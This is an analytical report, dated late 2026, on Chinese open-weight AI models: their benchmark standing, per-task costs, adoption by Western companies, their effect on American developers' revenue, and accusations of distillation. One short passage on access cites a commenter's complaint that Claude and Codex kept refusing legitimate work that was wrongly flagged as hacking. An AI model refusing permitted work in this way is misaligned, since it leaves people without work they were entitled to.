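K3's score fell from 60 to 44 because the index changed. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and a test on long documents, gave private tests more weight, and dropped a science test that had become too easy. Further revisions followed. K3 trailed GPT-6 Astra, which came out seven weeks after it, by one point on the older version of the index and by nine on the October version. The older version probably made the gap look too small, because an easy test cannot separate models that get nearly everything right.

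Evaluators also disagree about which closed model is best. In September, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, scored Astra higher, 166 to 164. Astra led in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A Chinese model that is strongest at programming will therefore seem closer to the frontier on an index with many programming tasks.

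The start and end dates used to measure the lag matter less. Moonshot published the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro about a week and a half after opening API access, so measuring to the release of the weights adds that much to the lag.

### What one coding task costs

Kimi models have become more expensive since K2.6, which cost $4 per million output tokens. K3 cost $15 at launch, and K3.1 Pro costs $10. In July, an average task on the Intelligence Index cost $0.94 with K3, slightly less than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04) and about half as much as with Opus 4.8 ($1.80). The same task cost $0.32 with GLM-5.2 and $0.04 with the older DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44 on the index.

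The cost of running a model depends as much on the number of tokens it uses as on the price of each. K3 produced 132 million output tokens to complete the index's tests. GPT-6 Astra needed 42 million on a slightly revised version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

The agent in the earlier example fixes a bug in a 50,000-token program in forty steps. It sends the program as new input once and then rereads it from the cache 39 times, for a total of 1.95 million cached tokens. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra writes 20,000 tokens along the way. Astra's list prices per million tokens are $8 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives prices of $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input (a 90% discount) and $10 for output.

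K3 wrote three times as much as GPT-6 Astra, and K3.1 Pro might also write three times as much. It might take more steps too, since K3 averaged 83 steps on AA-Briefcase and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 50. At that ratio, 40 steps would become 66.

| | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.40 | $0.78 | $0.80 | $1.98 |
| K3.1 Pro, same number of tokens | $0.10 | $0.39 | $0.20 | $0.69 |
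| K3.1 Pro, three times the output | $0.10 | $0.39 | $0.60 | $1.09 |
| K3.1 Pro, three times the output and 66 steps | $0.10 | $0.65 | $0.60 | $1.35 |

List prices for new input and output are about 75% lower, but the actual saving is 65% with equal token use and 32% in the last case. If K3.1 Pro also fails more often, it will need more reruns. At $1.35 a try, it remains cheaper per successful repair only if it succeeds at least 68% as often as Astra, not counting the time a programmer spends finding the failures.

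The measured cost of running a model depends on the task and can differ from what its list price suggests. K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index but more than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase, where K3 averaged $10.57 per task. GLM-5.3 has the same list price as GLM-5.2 but cost $0.68 per Intelligence Index task, about twice as much as GLM-5.2. A Chinese model can also save more than its list price suggests. K3.1 Pro's list price is half that of Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much per task, according to *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026).

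GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper American model, has the same list prices as K3.1 Pro for new input and output, and it scored 57 on the November index. Artificial Analysis plots scores against cost per task and marks the models that no other model beats on both. In November all of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a customer who cared only about those two measures would have had no reason to choose a Chinese model.

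## Why are Western developers and companies adopting them?

Western companies that use Chinese open-weight models most often cite low cost. Some also want to retrain a model for their own work or keep their data on servers they trust. Posit, an American company that makes tools for data scientists, described the trade-offs when it added Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 to its Posit AI service on August 10, 2026.

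### What Posit offered

Posit (2026) told customers that K3 and GLM-5.2 were much cheaper than the closed models they most resembled, though "a bit rougher on the edges". Its staff felt that K3 was somewhere between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They rated GLM-5.2 highly for programming but lower for data analysis, because it can't process images, including charts. These are impressions from internal use, not test scores.

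Posit charges 40% less per token for K3 than for Opus 5. The saving on the same text is larger, because the software that splits text into tokens for the newest Claude models produces about 35% more tokens per word. A document that is 100,000 tokens for K3 is about 135,000 for Opus 5. At Posit's prices, reading it costs $0.33 with K3 and $0.74 with Opus 5, a saving of 56%. Posit adds that K3 and GLM-5.2 reuse cached text slightly less efficiently than Claude does, which reduces the saving a little.

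Posit stores conversations with the models only if the customer agreed to it at sign-up. It did not name the company that runs K3 and GLM-5.2 on its behalf, so a customer with strict rules about where data goes would have to ask. Four days earlier, GitHub (2026) added K3 to its Copilot coding assistant and named the American company Fireworks AI as the host. On both services, a programmer picks the Chinese model from a menu and never deals with Moonshot.

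### The companies Congress examined

In their report of November 20, the House committees presented three case studies, Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, as examples of a wider risk. American companies may legally use Chinese models.

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The Wire China's *Cheap and open source Chinese AI models are taking off* (2025) reported that he preferred it to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". Airbnb later told the House committees investigating it that one customised Qwen model runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

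Airbnb's main safeguard is that it runs the models on a service provider's servers in the United States. It has no contract with a Chinese developer and has paid none. When the investigation opened in April, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that Chinese AI companies could hand data collected from Airbnb to their government, according to the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). By November the committees accepted that American hosting makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported.

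Anysphere went further and built its own product, Composer 2, by giving more training to a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It sold Composer 2 in its Cursor coding tool. Starting from Moonshot's model let Anysphere spend its money on teaching the model to program well, rather than on the expensive first stage of training. SpaceX has agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion, so the approach has evidently not deterred investors.

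DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash counted only families on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so it spent at least $125,000 in total, and possibly many times more. The company said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

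According to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen's July letter to DoorDash lists competitive ability, lower cost and greater customisation among the reasons a company might use such models. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

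### Price

Cost is the best-documented motive. The chief executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy have promoted Chinese models as a way to save money, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said in 2025 that his company had moved much of its work to Kimi K2, which he called "a ton cheaper" than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s AI is quietly making big inroads in Silicon Valley* (2025).

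Many of these users don't need the best model. In ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina who uses DeepSeek to find sales leads, estimated that more than 90% of people don't need Mythos or Fable.

But a company can save money without choosing a Chinese model. If each of Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries took 2,000 tokens to read and 200 to write, a year of summaries at Posit's prices would cost about $1.5 million with Opus 5, before counting its extra tokens, and about $370,000 with GLM-5.2. The same work would cost about $300,000 with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and about $90,000 with Gemma 4, a small open-weight model from Google. Chesky's comparison was with ChatGPT, so it explains why Airbnb wanted something cheaper but not why it chose Qwen over a cheap American model.

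Quality at a given price explains more. Posit found that GLM-5.2 costs about as much per token as Haiku 4.5 but programs more like the much more expensive Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. In their second finding, the committees similarly attribute the adoption of open-weight models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and say the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. This is good evidence about companies that need the weights, but a company that only wants inexpensive answers through an API can also choose a cheap closed model.

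### Speed

K3 and GLM-5.2 produced almost twice as many tokens per second as Anthropic's models in Posit's internal testing. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been using GLM-5.2 for his calendar, documents and email. He switched to K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch and found it "snappier" than Claude Fable.

Some of that speed comes from the host, which decides how many chips to use and how many customers share them. Fast output also doesn't guarantee a quick result, because a model that generates tokens twice as fast but uses three times as many takes 50% longer to finish. On Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks, K3 took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Speed is therefore a better reason to use K3 for short exchanges, where a person is waiting for each reply, than for long jobs.

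### Customisation

Companies that build their own models have the clearest reason to want open weights. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which kinds of training to allow and keep the resulting weights. A company that uses Qwen or Kimi can retrain the model however it likes and keep the new weights.

Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into a system called Snowdon and built its own model, Thomson-1, on top of it, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The company did this for document review, which it had previously run on Claude. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, argued that getting capable AI by specialising a strong open model costs a company less than paying for ever-larger models.

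The legal software company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of K3 and said that Tenet outperformed both K3 and American frontier models, including Fable 5. Harvey made the comparison itself, and a model trained for legal work should do well on legal work. Harvey chose to build on a Chinese model even though OpenAI is one of its investors.

Other American companies make it easier to customise open models. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a tool for this in 2025, and eight of the models it offered were versions of Qwen.

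### Control over data

Keeping prompts in house is a strong reason to prefer open weights, but there is less evidence that it drives American companies toward Chinese models. Airbnb uses a service provider, and customers of Posit and GitHub send their prompts to a host. They could also keep their data in the United States by using a closed American model, so American hosting mostly removes an objection to Chinese models rather than giving them a reason to choose one.

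The motive is stronger outside the United States. In Olsson's *Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash are now generally available*, the Swedish host Berget AI advertises that it runs both models on "sovereign Swedish infrastructure". A Swedish customer can use them without sending data to China or to an American company. An American open-weight model would offer the same protection, but Berget was retiring two such models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with older GLM models.

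### Fear of losing access to American models

In June 2026 customers saw how quickly they could lose access to a closed model. A Commerce Department order of June 12 led Anthropic to switch off Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so a company with a French engineer in its Boston office would have had to block that engineer's access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

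The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had lasted 18 days.

Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the embargo did lasting damage to trust in American technology. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent European customers looking for other suppliers, and he expects a similar reaction now. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the embargo "another wake-up call" for Europe. Some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 AI projects meant to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

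Kerry's evidence is mostly about governments that want their own AI, not companies choosing Chinese models. The timing also counts against fear of a cutoff as the main cause, because companies were adopting Chinese models before the June order. Airbnb was using Qwen by October 2025, Anysphere had built Composer 2 by April, and Chinese models took the lead among OpenRouter's most-used models around the start of May. Demand for K3 surged in July, a month after the order, but K3 was also much better than its predecessor, and the usage figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

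American models can also refuse individual requests. A Slashdot commenter complained that Claude and OpenAI's Codex kept blocking work that was wrongly flagged as hacking. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but the House committees had a similar concern. An aide told CNBC that they were examining whether companies and cyber defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

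Open weights protect a customer from a cutoff only if the customer keeps a copy or can find another host. Berget stopped offering GLM-5.2 on September 18, about three months after the model's release, and Posit expects to rotate its models regularly. Unlike Anthropic's customers in June, customers of either company can move to another host, but moving takes work.

### Who declines to use them

Some US government departments have banned Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. A State Department spokesperson told CNBC that Chinese models are designed to advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent. Private companies that avoid the models over similar concerns have little reason to announce it, so public statements probably make adoption look more widespread than it is.

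Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks too few companies refuse to use Chinese models. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower initial cost. Airbnb's use of American servers is a counterexample on data security, but it doesn't address flaws in the model itself.

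Many adopters use Chinese models for only some of their work. Thomson Reuters moved document review off Claude but did not announce a complete switch, and Posit still offers Claude alongside K3.

### Why their use is hard to trace

A buyer who wants to avoid Chinese models may not be able to tell which products contain them. Cursor, an American coding tool, offers a model called Composer 2 that is built on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. If a bank banned Moonshot's models and then bought Cursor, its programmers could break the rule every day without knowing it, because the seller is American and the model's name doesn't reveal its origin.

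In the autumn of 2025, programmers had already pointed to signs that an earlier Composer model and Windsurf, a rival coding assistant, used Chinese models. Neither Cursor nor Windsurf's owner, Cognition AI, had publicly confirmed this when Al Jazeera reported the evidence that November. Outsiders who can't see a model's weights have to infer its origin from such signs, and further training may remove some of them.

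Financial records don't help much in tracking adoption either. Airbnb and DoorDash, two of the companies in the report, had paid Chinese developers nothing, so a search for payments to Alibaba would have missed both. Download counts are no better, because one download can supply a whole company and every product it sells.

The committees' first finding is that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models but that much of this use is hard to track. The claim about tracking is well supported, but the evidence for wide use is weaker, because the 41% of downloads that the committees cite is a worldwide share and doesn't show how many downloaders are American. The case studies show that large companies use the models for real work, but the committees did not choose the cases at random. Chesky had publicly praised Qwen before the investigation began, and the press had already reported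 Composer 2's origin. The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that in November the administration was considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Airbnb could comply easily because it knows which model it runs, but a company that bought its chatbot from a supplier would need the supplier to tell it the model's origin.

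## Do cheap open models undermine the American bet on frontier models?

Cheap open models have made it harder to charge a premium for routine AI work. But as of early December 2026, they had not stopped the leading American developers from raising money or releasing better models. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn, but the timing suggests that American rivals were more responsible than Chinese ones. Anthropic's revenue kept rising, even though the company sells some of the most expensive models.

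### The bet, and two ways to lose it

Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States bet its AI leadership on frontier models, the most capable ones available, and that this strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. The Washington think tank CSIS published the analysis on September 14.

The United States has clearly bet on frontier models. Just Security says the US government tried for most of a decade to preserve the country's lead by controlling access to advanced chips and other key technologies. Investors made a similar bet. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted in July that the valuations OpenAI and Anthropic hoped for depended on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative.

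"Losing ground" is a vaguer claim. Chinese models already handle about half the tokens on OpenRouter, so American developers have lost ground in usage there. But they could lose most routine requests and still build the best models, as long as their remaining customers paid enough to cover the training. The bet fails only if cheap models take away so much revenue that American developers can't afford to stay ahead, or if leadership depends on whose models people use rather than whose are best.

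### How open weights hold prices down

Almost any cloud company can sell access to an open-weight model, whereas selling access to Claude requires Anthropic's agreement. In July DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Outside hosts pay for chips, electricity and staff but not for training, so competition between them pushes the price toward the cost of running the model.

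A closed developer needs to earn more than that. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than the coming year's commitment. Some of that computing will serve paying customers, but the plan works only if revenue keeps growing.

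Open models limit how much extra a closed developer can charge for better quality, but they don't force it to match the hosts' prices. Suppose an open model repairs a bug for $1 but fails one time in five, and each failure costs $10 of a programmer's time. The average repair then costs $3, so the customer would pay up to $3 for a closed model that never failed. If a new version of the open model at the same price fails only one time in twenty, the average falls to $1.50, and so does the most the closed developer can charge. Quality improvements in Chinese models can therefore push down American prices as much as price cuts can.

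Moonshot has weakened this mechanism for its own models. It asks cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3, according to the Tencent News article *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点* (陈, 2026). At the full 30%, a host that needs $0.70 to cover its costs has to charge $1.

### What routing does to the bill

A company can save money and still use the best models by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, a practice called model routing. Suppose it sends 1,000 equal-sized requests a day to a closed model at $1 each, then finds an open model that can handle 90% of them at a twentieth of the price. It now pays $45 for those 900 requests and $100 for the 100 that still go to the closed model. Its daily bill falls by about 85%, from $1,000 to $145, and the closed developer loses 90% of its revenue from this customer.

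The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Bill without routing | Bill with routing | Saving | Closed developer's revenue after routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests are the same size | $1,000 | $145 | 85% | $100 |
| The closed model has to redo a tenth of the open model's work | $1,000 | $235 | 76% | $190 |
| Each hard request costs ten times as much as an easy one | $1,900 | $1,045 | 45% | $1,000 |

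The least realistic assumption is that all requests are the same size. Sorting an email may take a few hundred tokens, while a coding agent can use two million to fix one bug. If the hard requests are also the large ones, a closed developer can lose nine-tenths of its requests and keep more than half its revenue. So even if open models eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, as an investor quoted by Axios forecasts, the effect on OpenAI and Anthropic would be less alarming than that figure suggests.

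The saving also depends on the price ratio. According to The Economist's figures, the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests in July cost 2.9 times as much with Claude Fable 5 as with K3. With K3 as the open model, the saving in the equal-sized case would be 59%. DeepSeek's far cheaper model would save more on each request it handled, but it was less capable than K3 and would presumably handle fewer.

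A test by Cursor gave a result close to the simple example. According to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026), building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 when Cursor split the job between its own Composer model and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a saving of about 87%. Cursor sells Composer, so it had reason to publicise a job that suited routing. Both sellers in the cheaper arrangement were American, although Composer 2 is a further-trained version of a Moonshot model. Routing takes work away from the most expensive models, but the money doesn't necessarily go to China.

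### Falling prices, and who caused them

The average price that businesses pay fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 by early October, 陈 reports. An average like this can fall because sellers cut prices or because buyers switch to cheaper models, and both happened in 2026.

*Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) reports that even after OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, DeepSeek's new V4 Flash cost 60% less per task and scored only one point lower on the Intelligence Index. By September, Luna was easily the most used American model on OpenRouter, so the low price seems to have attracted users. But at a fifth of the old price, a developer has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same amount.

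In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 at half the previous price, and Anthropic then priced Opus 5.5 20% below its predecessor. 陈 says OpenAI cut its price mainly to win business customers from Anthropic. Other American companies were also putting pressure on prices. In August Meta released models that performed competitively at a much lower cost, and SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Prices would probably have fallen even without Chinese models, though perhaps not as far or as fast.

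Customers were looking for savings. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The same article describes a finance chief whose company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That company could save a lot by using Claude less, even without switching models.

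### OpenAI's flat autumn

The most striking evidence for Williams's argument is OpenAI's recent revenue. At the end of November, the company was generating revenue at a rate of roughly $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

However, the timing doesn't fit well with Chinese models as the main cause. Use of the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter tripled in June, and K3 followed in July. Yet *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. Some of the effect may have been delayed, because large companies have to repeat security reviews and rewrite their software before they switch. But a delay would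 not explain why growth was so strong just as the cheap models were spreading.

People inside OpenAI mainly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 over the same period after its release. But GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, so it can't explain a flat October. Neither can the rival models that Forlini mentions, since Google's Neon appeared in the second half of November and Amazon's Ergo in December.

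OpenAI's price cuts and competition from Anthropic are more plausible explanations, since both began before October. 虎嗅网 reports that spending by individual users also grew less than OpenAI expected, and someone who pays for a ChatGPT subscription isn't routing requests to DeepSeek. OpenAI passed 100 million paying ChatGPT users around the start of December, so consumer subscriptions are a large part of its business.

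The figure is also unreliable. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates annualised revenue, and such estimates follow no accounting standard. AI stocks fell in October after a report that the number was much lower than investors had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Two flat months in an informal estimate are weak evidence of a lasting decline, whatever the cause.

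### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to the research firm Sacra, which took the figures from the company's share-sale filing. Revenue for the nine months was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. If cheap open models were taking revenue from closed developers, Anthropic should have been among the first to lose it, because it depends heavily on businesses and programmers, the customers best able to switch.

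Anthropic's growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company went back to making an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Chinese competition may have contributed, since K3 came out in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers other explanations: customers disliked several versions of Opus, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and AI use may dip in the summer. OpenRouter's data support the point about OpenAI. In the week of September 7 to 13, developers there spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years, a shift between two expensive American suppliers.

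Investors were still willing to finance frontier training. Landymore reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, more than any previous listing. On December 4 the shares traded 45% above their initial price. But OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money and had cut the target for its latest round to $20 billion.

Anthropic is more exposed than its growth suggests, though. It warns investors in its prospectus that some large customers have no long-term contracts and could cut their spending, according to *Anthropic招股书曝光* (吕, 2026). Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the top 1% of customers bring in about 80% of business revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At one point, Cursor and GitHub Copilot supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Both now also offer cheaper models of Chinese origin. If they steered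 more of their users to those models, Anthropic would lose a lot of revenue even if it kept both as customers.

### Why falling prices have not meant falling revenue

Total use has grown faster than prices have fallen. At the 41% lower average price, sellers earn the same amount if customers use 69% more tokens, and use has been growing much faster than that. EconoTimes reports that spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold while paid tokens rose 44-fold, which implies that the average price there fell by about 83%. Some OpenRouter customers had probably moved from other services, so the market as a whole must have grown more slowly.

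American developers can lose market share and still gain business. In May, the leading American and Chinese models handled about equal numbers of tokens on OpenRouter. In June, American use rose by two-thirds while Chinese use tripled, so the American share of the combined total fell from 50% to about 36%. Cheap models are also used for work that nobody would have paid for at the old prices, such as having an agent check every document in an archive, which takes no business from OpenAI or Anthropic.

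Revenue growth can't protect the developers of closed models indefinitely if the gap in quality keeps shrinking. Suppose a new frontier model earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until an open model matches it. A six-month lead would bring in $12 billion toward training the next model, but a three-month lead would bring in only $6 billion. Anthropic makes a similar point in its prospectus, where it says growth in use and revenue depends on a steady supply of new models. The length of the lead and the number of customers who will pay for it therefore matter more than the price of any one Chinese model.

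The pressure on American developers could also ease if China stops making its most powerful models freely downloadable, as Fedasiuk (2026) expects in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*. Companies would still have the existing weights, and competition between hosts would keep prices low for models of that ability. But those models would fall behind, and American developers could charge more for anything better.

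### Does leadership depend on adoption or the frontier?

Even if American companies profit from frontier models, the United States might not lead in AI. Chan says the race is about who uses the models and how, as well as who has the best ones. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that Washington is racing to build frontier models while missing a second race to spread the technology. Munga writes that African developers choose models on practical grounds: what they can afford, what they can get, and how much control they keep.

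Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption helps Chinese developers improve their models, which brings more adoption. The loop is probably weaker for open models than for closed ones. DeepSeek can learn from the requests that reach its own API, but it can learn from people who run downloaded copies only if they publish their work. Downloads don't pay for training either. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Alibaba is debating internally whether to keep spreading its models freely or protect its revenue.

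Graylin, a former technology executive who worked in China for many years, makes the fullest case against relying on frontier models. He disputes a belief he finds common in Washington, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work) will gain a lasting and decisive advantage. He argues that AI development has no finish line, that the American lead has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and that the best model changes too often for anyone to dominate. If good models are cheap and plentiful, he argues, the advantage goes to the country that uses them across its economy.

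The case for investing in frontier models is strongest where the second-best model is worth little. A company that sorts invoices can use the tenth-best model. But if only the best model can find a flaw in an enemy's network or design a working drug, the country that has it can act on the discovery first. Such leads exist in hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability.

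Graylin replies that such leads are brief, and cites tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. But that is one American company catching another, which isn't evidence of how quickly China can catch up. His argument about the armed forces is better. The US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for secret work, and Graylin cites reports that it planned operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If the American lead is three months and certification takes twelve, soldiers receive a model about nine months behind what anyone can download. However, Washington could shorten the certification process, and it would then benefit from the better model.

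Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead grows by itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, a developer three months ahead today could be much further ahead in a year, and current adoption figures would matter little. The record so far supports Graylin, since the gap narrowed over the period he measured. The American models released in November widened it again, but one round of releases is not enough to show that the trend has changed.

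Others see no need to choose between frontier leadership and openness. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that America should pursue both, and Brookings says it needs both open and closed models. Doing both would address the concern about adoption, but it would not relieve the pressure on prices. A good American open-weight model would compete for the same routine work as Qwen or Kimi, and hosts could use it to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic just as easily.

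## How far does Chinese progress rest on copying American models?

Chinese developers have very probably trained their models on a great deal of text generated by Claude, GPT and other American models, but it is much less clear how far their progress depends on this text. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies called such copying the core of the companies' development strategy. The details they published better support the narrower claim that copying speeds up the later stages of training. Even that speedup would shorten the lead that American developers rely on to fund their next models.

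### What distillation transfers

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), saves the answers and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on them. If a prompt contains a broken program, the teacher might reply with a diagnosis and a repair, and training makes the student more likely to produce each token of that reply. After many thousands of examples, the student can take the same approach to programs it has never seen.

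The teacher can also invent tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts so that reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes better answers more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese developers using Claude in these ways.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how effective the method can be. The researchers trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, and it solved 47% of the problems from a mathematics competition. They fine-tuned another copy on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's larger models, and it solved 72.6%.

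However, an API customer receives only text, not the teacher model's weights, architecture or training software. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot could not have learned from Claude's answers how to keep training stable for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest. A model also gets most of its general knowledge from the first stage of training, on trillions of tokens, while distilled examples cover only what somebody thought to ask. Anthropic warns that safeguards are unlikely to carry over either.

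### When copying breaks the rules

Anthropic notes that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and R1's licence lets anybody train on its answers. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A Boston startup may therefore train a rival model on R1's answers, but it would break its contract with Anthropic if it used Claude's. A Beijing company that opened accounts under false details to train on Claude's answers would also be evading the ban on sales in China.

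Distillation may not amount to theft of intellectual property. It doesn't involve taking the model's weights, and American copyright law protects only works with human authors, so Anthropic may not own a copyright in what Claude writes. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), Beijing's first direct reply to the accusations about Kimi K3, says they have no evidence or legal basis and apply a double standard. The ministry adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

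That comparison is weak where the Chinese developer's licence allows the practice. The ministry could have said more about the data American companies used to train their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle authors' copyright case over pirated books.

### The accusations from February to July

On February 12, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were running "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy its models. It said the developers were also using its models to filter training data and to stand in for human feedback. Google and xAI have made similar complaints. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) summarised OpenAI's memo for the committee in April on behalf of the America First Policy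 Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

Anthropic followed on February 23 with figures for three companies and added Alibaba in the summer. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes Anthropic's letter to lawmakers about Alibaba. In September, Anthropic published a larger count, which the American radio station WDEZ reported.

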